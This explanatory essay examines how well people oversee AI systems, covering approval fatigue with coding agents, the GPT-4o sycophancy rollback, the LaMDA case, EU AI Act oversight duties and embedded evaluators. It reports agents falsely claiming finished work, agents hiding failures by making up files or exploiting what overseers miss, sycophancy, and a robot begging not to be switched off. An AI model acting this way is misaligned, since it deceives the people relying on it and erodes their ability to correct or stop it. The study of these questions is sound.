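A chatbot usually gives one authoritative response. A search engine returns a list of sources, and a reader who compares them may notice that they disagree. The chatbot has already chosen what to include, so the reader loses that reason for doubt. It also merges the intermediate steps into finished prose, which hides its reasoning. In a spreadsheet, the formulas show the assumptions behind a total, and a reader can find the one that is wrong.

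The other two features concern how chatbots reply. They tend to agree with users and build on what they say, which puts less pressure on people to defend or change a plan than a colleague's objections would. Chatbots also rarely signal that an answer is open to dispute. Many end by offering several next steps, so the user thinks about what to do next instead of whether to accept the answer.

Ghosh and colleagues draw on other people's research and did not test the four features separately. Users can always ask a chatbot for counterarguments, but this leaves it to them to contest the answer. Friction is not useful in itself, as the failed experiments with hard-to-read fonts showed. A pause helps only if it gives people something to judge, and many AI agents interrupt their users constantly while telling them very little.

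### One task, from plan to summary

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a club's billing program handle refunds. The agent proposes a plan to read the existing code, add refunds to the calculation of each member's balance, and run the tests. The developer can see these steps but not the decisions the agent will make in cases the plan doesn't cover, such as a refund that arrives after a charge has been cancelled.

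Developers put a good deal of effort into planning an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many drafted plans with the agent and broke large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Even so, several developers, including that one, later treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done.

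Next, the agent asks for permission to act. The prompt typically shows a command, which the developer approves or refuses without seeing its effect on the files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 reports analysed for that paper. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts lacked information users needed (a few reports fell into both groups).

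As it works, the agent produces a log of its actions and often an account of its reasoning. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked for these, and the rest skimmed them. That may be reasonable for small jobs that the agent finishes quickly. The account is also unreliable. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time but still sounded very confident.

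Finally, the agent reports that refunds now work and all tests pass, but its summary may not mention which cases the tests leave out. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 41% often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. If the developer finds a fault and asks for a correction, the review starts again because the agent may have changed other things while fixing it.

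The developer has now approved a plan, several commands and a finished program without having to work out what a refund should do to a member's balance.

### An old problem with automation

Lisanne Bainbridge described this situation in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work, and a person watches it and steps in when something unusual happens. But people maintain the skill and knowledge they need to step in by doing routine work. As the machine improves, its operator gets less practice and the remaining cases become more unusual.

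*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and brings together problems that develop at different speeds. Skill fades over months or years. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means, can disappear within an afternoon if the agent takes forty actions while its user reads email. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention among people who must approve many requests, most of them harmless. A break may cure the fatigue, and an hour reading the code may restore awareness, but neither brings back a lost skill.

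### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly.

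A 97% approval rate is almost no evidence of how carefully people review requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 999 of them and a reviewer who never reads anything would approve all 1,000, so their approval rates would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. People push back far more when the same product shows them a plan, which they can evaluate. That difference is more suggestive, but people may also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a command.

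To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other prompts.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the fall could also arise if people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. It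 didn't report how long people spent on each prompt, which would have been the most direct sign of reflexive clicking.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same decline over months of code review. When an agent submits a change to a public software project, a human reviewer normally decides whether to accept it. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

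In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best, because reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to write about. The coding agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The typical time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The change probably spent most of that time in a queue, so the increase can't show whether people read more or less carefully.

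Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to review the agents' actions much more closely than other developers do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because an agent can delete a file or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers.

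### Choosing not to check

Approving something without reading it can be a sensible decision. Suppose that a check takes ten minutes, that the agent has made a mistake in 2% of such tasks, that the check would catch half of the mistakes, and that a mistake costs five hours to put right. Checking then saves an average of

0.02 × 0.5 × 300 minutes = 3 minutes

and isn't worth the ten it takes. If the mistake would cost 100 hours, the saving is 60 minutes and the check is well worth it.

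In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, when the task bored them or when the AI had done well before. One participant knew about the skipped checks and blamed a lack of discipline, not awareness. Others had not noticed at the time. A second participant, when very busy, "might not even realize", and a third became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

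The interviews relied on people's memories of their own behaviour. In the second part of the study, the researchers watched 36 people with at least basic Python work through six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the checks supplied with the task, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

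In one task, which closely resembled the billing example, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). After the first three tasks, they saw how well their solutions had performed and then completed three more. The table shows how far their checking went in each round.

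| Participants' handling of silent defects | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required minimum | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly every participant checked something. Many reran an example or asked the agent to review its own code, but these checks were unlikely to expose the defect. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it.

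Participants' ratings after each task help to distinguish deliberate delegation from an unnoticed loss of scrutiny. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, but in 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They judged their own effort better, rating their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. So they had some idea of how much they had checked, but not of whether it was enough. In terms of the calculation above, they overestimated the chance that their check would catch a mistake.

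The defects varied in difficulty, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task, so 39% is not a general rate for missed errors. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant, which may have led them to check less than they would at work.

People don't always take more care when the stakes are real, though. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were least likely to approve a request without close review when it was to read passwords or other sensitive files (21% often did so) and most likely when it was for internet access (36%), which suggests some attention to risk. But the 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. They may use agents more, or have other safeguards in place. Still, this result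 is hard to reconcile with the idea that people save their attention for the cases that matter.

### Does overseeing weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". To check an agent, a person needs knowledge of the subject, sustained attention and a readiness to doubt. People keep these abilities by using them, but agents take over much of the work that exercises them. They argue that the longer people rely on agents, the worse they become at catching mistakes, and that those who learn a job alongside an agent may never acquire the skill. Their position paper collects evidence from other sources and reports no experiment.

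That evidence includes a small study of brain activity, which found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. We would expect people who do less of the writing to show less of the brain activity that goes with it. Measurements taken during assisted work can't by themselves establish that people have lost a skill, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

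Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's 2026 work on "cognitive surrender" is more relevant. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) explains that people surrender when they adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, using neither intuition nor deliberate thought. This differs from offloading, which means handing a well-defined job to a tool, such as a spell-checker. Shaw and Nave found that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong, which matches the misplaced confidence in the programming experiment. But surrender describes what people do while an answer is in front of them, and someone who surrenders today might still judge well without the AI tomorrow.

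The idea that lost skill would matter has better support. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One person they interviewed also felt that relying on AI had left their coding skills "rusty". But there is still no demonstration that supervising agents turns advanced programmers into intermediate ones.

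Much of this evidence also concerns people who use AI, not people who oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues treat the two together because an agent's user normally oversees it too. The distinction matters when an organisation appoints separate reviewers, because someone who looks for faults in agents' work all day, and regularly learns which ones they missed, might get better at finding them.

### The feedback loop

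Tired overseers could also affect the agents themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop with the following steps.

1. An overseer who is tired or has lost track of the work approves quickly, and accepts an explanation if it reads smoothly.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to evaluate or train the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce what wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
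4. These make it still easier to approve without thinking, and the loop begins again.

An overseer's fatigue can weaken the training signal for sound plans without anyone intending it. Suppose an alert overseer approves 95% of sound plans and 40% of faulty ones. Sound plans are then 55 percentage points more likely to be approved, so training on these approvals strongly favours them. If the same overseer, when tired, approves 98% of sound plans and 88% of faulty ones, the advantage shrinks to 10 points. Anything else that affects approval, such as a plan's tone or length, then matters relatively more.

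The loop is a hypothesis, labelled "potential" in the paper. Some evidence supports individual steps. The testers' falling refusal rate is consistent with the first, and experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that training on approval can make errors more convincing, at least when the reward doesn't depend on correctness. But Mitchell and colleagues don't show that a company has trained an agent on hurried approvals, or that agents' summaries have become easier to skim as a result. Programming also has a partial defence, because developers can train agents on test results and on whether users undo a change. Neither signal depends on how much attention anyone paid when approving the work.

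The paper also warns that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is likely to notice. It cites research in which agents hid their failures, for instance by making up files. An agent that could predict which parts of its work nobody would inspect could leave its problems in those parts.

### Will people adapt?

One objection is that these problems are limited to beginners. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn to supervise agents too, in which case designing for a passing phase would be a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the older tools were less demanding to use. Someone using a search engine evaluates the documents it returns, whereas someone supervising an agent must authorise its actions while keeping track of a long plan. They add that a growing number of users report trouble staying attentive, and that agents are changing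 too quickly for people to catch up. Those are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but they don't show that people aren't adapting.

Some of the best evidence on how supervision changes comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

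That is plausible, and it is a better way to supervise than clicking through prompts. Another possible explanation for the figures is that when an agent never asks for permission, its user can only object by interrupting. More interruptions also do not mean that people catch more of the dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

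Experience alone doesn't appear to make people better at catching errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who had used agents more were no better at fixing silent defects. In Wu and colleagues' survey, among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

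The participants in the programming experiment improved, from fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of this, but they had also just learned which of their programs were wrong. The lesson may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

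In ordinary work, people are seldom corrected so promptly. A developer who approves a command that deletes a database will probably hear about it the same day. But a billing program that ignores refunds can run for months before a member complains, and by then the developer may have approved thousands of other requests.

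## Do these effects reach the people who set rules and approve releases?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers, freelancers, students or programmers. A regulator or a laboratory's head of safety usually has more expertise, more time and colleagues who can object. They also have less direct contact with the model, and a regulator may know it only through test scores, briefings and arena rankings. The model's interaction style could then affect the decision through other people's judgements, even if it doesn't influence the decision-maker directly.

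In a 2023 study, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no sign that the civil servants deferred more to the algorithm. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made these officials unusually wary of algorithms.

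Other evidence on public decisions comes from people playing the part of officials. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that an algorithm's advice can change how people weigh evidence and responsibility even when they keep the formal authority to decide. In one experiment that Ji cites, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 2,140 lay people took part in simulated government decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting loans.

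Both experiments used predictions or risk scores, which have no conversational tone, so the claim that a chatbot's fluency or warmth sways officials is an inference from evidence about other groups. There is also a detailed record of one bad decision by people who approve releases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

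The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

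Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

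These testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, discourages it. The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

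The people who approved the model relied on a record of users' approval, which had the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings used in training. OpenAI does not report that the model charmed the approvers themselves. The staff who noticed a problem were those who had examined the model most closely, so experienced judges can catch a fault that users' ratings conceal. But the testers' judgment can look more reliable in hindsight than it was. Staff may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened.

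OpenAI then changed its approval rules. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress. The company said it would now treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

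The first account also includes a promise to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery that users tire of, but less with false beliefs they never notice.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Four months later, OpenAI changed another decision because users liked a model's manner. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model felt cold, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The following week it announced it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

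Attachment was only one reason for the protests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that the company had been wrong to remove models people depended on for their work. Someone who had spent months adapting prompts to GPT-4o had a practical reason to want it back.

Bringing the model back was not necessarily a mistake. It was not the update OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and customers are entitled to a say in how a product talks to them. But the episode shows that users who like a model's manner can make it harder for a company to retire it. That would matter more if the company were retiring the model because of a safety fault that users couldn't see.

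The number of users who felt this way is uncertain. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then most people would have had to pay to use it, so the figure understates how many liked it.

### A tester persuaded by conversation

The best-known case of a tester won over by a model is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who began checking in autumn 2021 whether the company's chatbot LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. During long conversations about religion, rights and fear of being switched off, Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was a person. He told managers, invited a lawyer to represent the chatbot and, in June 2022, made his claim public in the *Washington Post*. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the evidence and found it did not support the claim. The company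 put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

Lemoine told the newspaper that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. That order matters for an evaluator because a model answering a user's questions will readily support what the user already believes. When Lemoine asked LaMDA about its feelings, it answered fluently.

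Lemoine's case shows that someone with technical knowledge and a testing role can still be persuaded, but one case can't establish how often this happens or whether someone without his religious convictions would have reacted the same way to the same conversations. Google's other reviewers were not persuaded, so the case also illustrates how an organisation can contain one person's error. They may have found it easier to resist because they were reviewing Lemoine's evidence and had not spent months talking to LaMDA.

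Stopping a system is one of an overseer's main duties, and an experiment with a robot suggests that an apparent inner life could interfere with it. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. For 43 of them, the robot used a few scripted sentences to object and beg to stay on, and 13 left it on. The others took longer to switch it off than people whose robot had stayed silent. The decision had no practical consequences, though, and a robot in the room may arouse more sympathy than text on a screen.

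Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a broader version of this argument in August 2025. He warned that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness without necessarily having any experience. He argued that many people would believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights, so companies should design AI that does not seem conscious. Anthropic treats whether AI could be conscious as an open question. It began a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

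Someone can hold either position and still distrust a chatbot's own account of its feelings, since a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. The positions differ on which mistake to guard against. Suleyman's design would remove a cue that can mislead overseers, but if some future system did have experiences, the design would also make them easier to overlook. Anthropic's approach keeps that possibility in view, but a company's public concern for its models may make people more willing to see feelings in fluent text and more reluctant to shut a system down.

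### Laws that ask people to resist automation bias

The European Union's AI Act tries to protect human judgement by law. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations;
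- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

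The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The duties concern high-risk systems in use, so Article 14 would not have governed OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update.

Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily enable people to resist it. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the algorithm, who then takes the blame for failures that began with the agency or the developer. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite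 Green, similarly argue that governance frameworks for AI agents list what overseers must understand and approve but rarely address whether anyone can realistically do so at each decision.

Green's second point is why weak oversight can be worse than none. Suppose a benefits system makes 100 serious errors a year and its reviewers catch 20 of them. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the reviewers prevent 20 errors. If it adopted the system only because the reviewers made it look safe, the review led to 80 additional errors, ignoring any that staff would have made without the system.

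There is still a good case for keeping the rules. Some duties don't depend on constant attention. A caseworker who happens to notice an absurd result needs the power to overrule it, and engineers can't easily add a safe way to stop a system after something has gone wrong. A legal duty also gives people harmed by a decision grounds for a complaint.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the system. Lawmakers could add these requirements to Article 14 without repealing it. The requirements would be demanding because an agency would have to test its own reviewers on cases with known errors.

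### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does, and says they should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

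An article by Сизов on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks.

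OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, along with Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models misbehave, and Goodfire, which analyses models' inner workings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

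The published terms for three of the arrangements differ most in what the company can keep out of a public report.

| Assessor | Team or duration | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | That Anthropic removed something, and whether METR thinks this was justified |
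| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

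These terms give readers more warning than some earlier ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw at any point, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Under the new arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see the full report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work "an essential part" of the agreement.

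According to the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, another of Apollo Research's terms bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This could keep both casual reassurances and casual warnings out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

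Even when evaluators have the right to describe what was redacted, readers cannot use those descriptions to check the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories in the table. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

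When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore knows METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it must trust METR's interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

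How far to trust it depends partly on METR's independence, which critics had questioned before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR, unlike a bank examiner, has too few staff and only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

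Rules on money, equity and friendship, like those that keep auditors independent, do little to limit the effects of style. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but its staff will read large numbers of transcripts of the models' behaviour. Their attention may decline, as it does in people who approve one agent request after another. They will also review OpenAI's safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. Whoever writes a safety case, like the lone adviser in the debate experiments, argues for one side and chooses which evidence to present.

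Working inside a company may add to this problem. An assessor who learns what a test result means from the test's designers could adopt their assumptions, as Ghanem suspects reviewers do when they see a machine's verdict first. There is no evidence that this has happened to METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, whose staff specialize in finding faults in models. Their access also helps them check what they are told. Transluce can run some of its own tests and read the models' raw reasoning, so its staff don't have to rely only on polished answers or OpenAI's explanation of them.

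## Which changes help people judge for themselves?

Some remedies for the influence of style are applied after people have judged. For example, style control adjusts a ranking, and counterfactual training pairs adjust a reward model. Debate and AI critiques add a second AI to argue with the first. Other remedies try to change how people reach a verdict by altering what they do before accepting an AI's answer, how the interface presents it, which questions the rating form includes, or how an organisation manages its reviewers.

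### Distrust is not independence

Telling people to trust AI less would make them accept fewer wrong answers, but probably fewer right ones too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter goal, which is people's "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act accordingly. A test of a remedy therefore has to track four outcomes, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names as follows.

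| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A stern warning then leads the reviewer to reject a third of the answers they would have accepted, right and wrong alike, so they now accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Fewer errors get through, but the reviewer has become worse at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 30 points to 20. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, the number of correct verdicts falls from 80 to 60. The warning may still be worthwhile when a wrong answer is dangerous, but a good remedy would lead the reviewer to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

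### Thinking before accepting an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

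Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
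| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It may also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. That estimate is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but it suggests that some of the gain came from people being more cautious about the AI's suggestions in general.

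The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Forcing also mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the other participants, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

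In the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says that participants disliked the forcing designs. The published ratings support this only weakly. Participants found these designs more complex, but their willingness to use them often was only slightly lower (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), and the difference was not significant. Riva, also quoted in the article, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the extra mental effort, but says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand it.

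Later tests have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar with an AI's help. They were less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they got a partial explanation and had to work out the rest than when they got no explanation. Full explanations worked even better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing methods tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

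Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

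According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group that got them accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that got no questions. In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group gave *less* accurate feedback than the group without questions. That analysis also reverses which tasks were easier, so the researchers may have coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. If they did, the adjusted result would support the method. The published results don't establish whether questions about assumptions reduce overreliance.

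Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but those who answered only these questions accepted flawed drafts most often. An organisation that chooses a forcing method based on what its reviewers prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

### Telling reviewers what counts as evidence

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that universities use in admissions. Human proctors watch recordings of each session afterwards, helped by software that flags possible cheating. One detector uses keystroke rhythm to flag possible copy-typing, in which someone types out text from another source instead of composing it. Proctors are supposed to look for independent evidence in the video before they uphold an alert.

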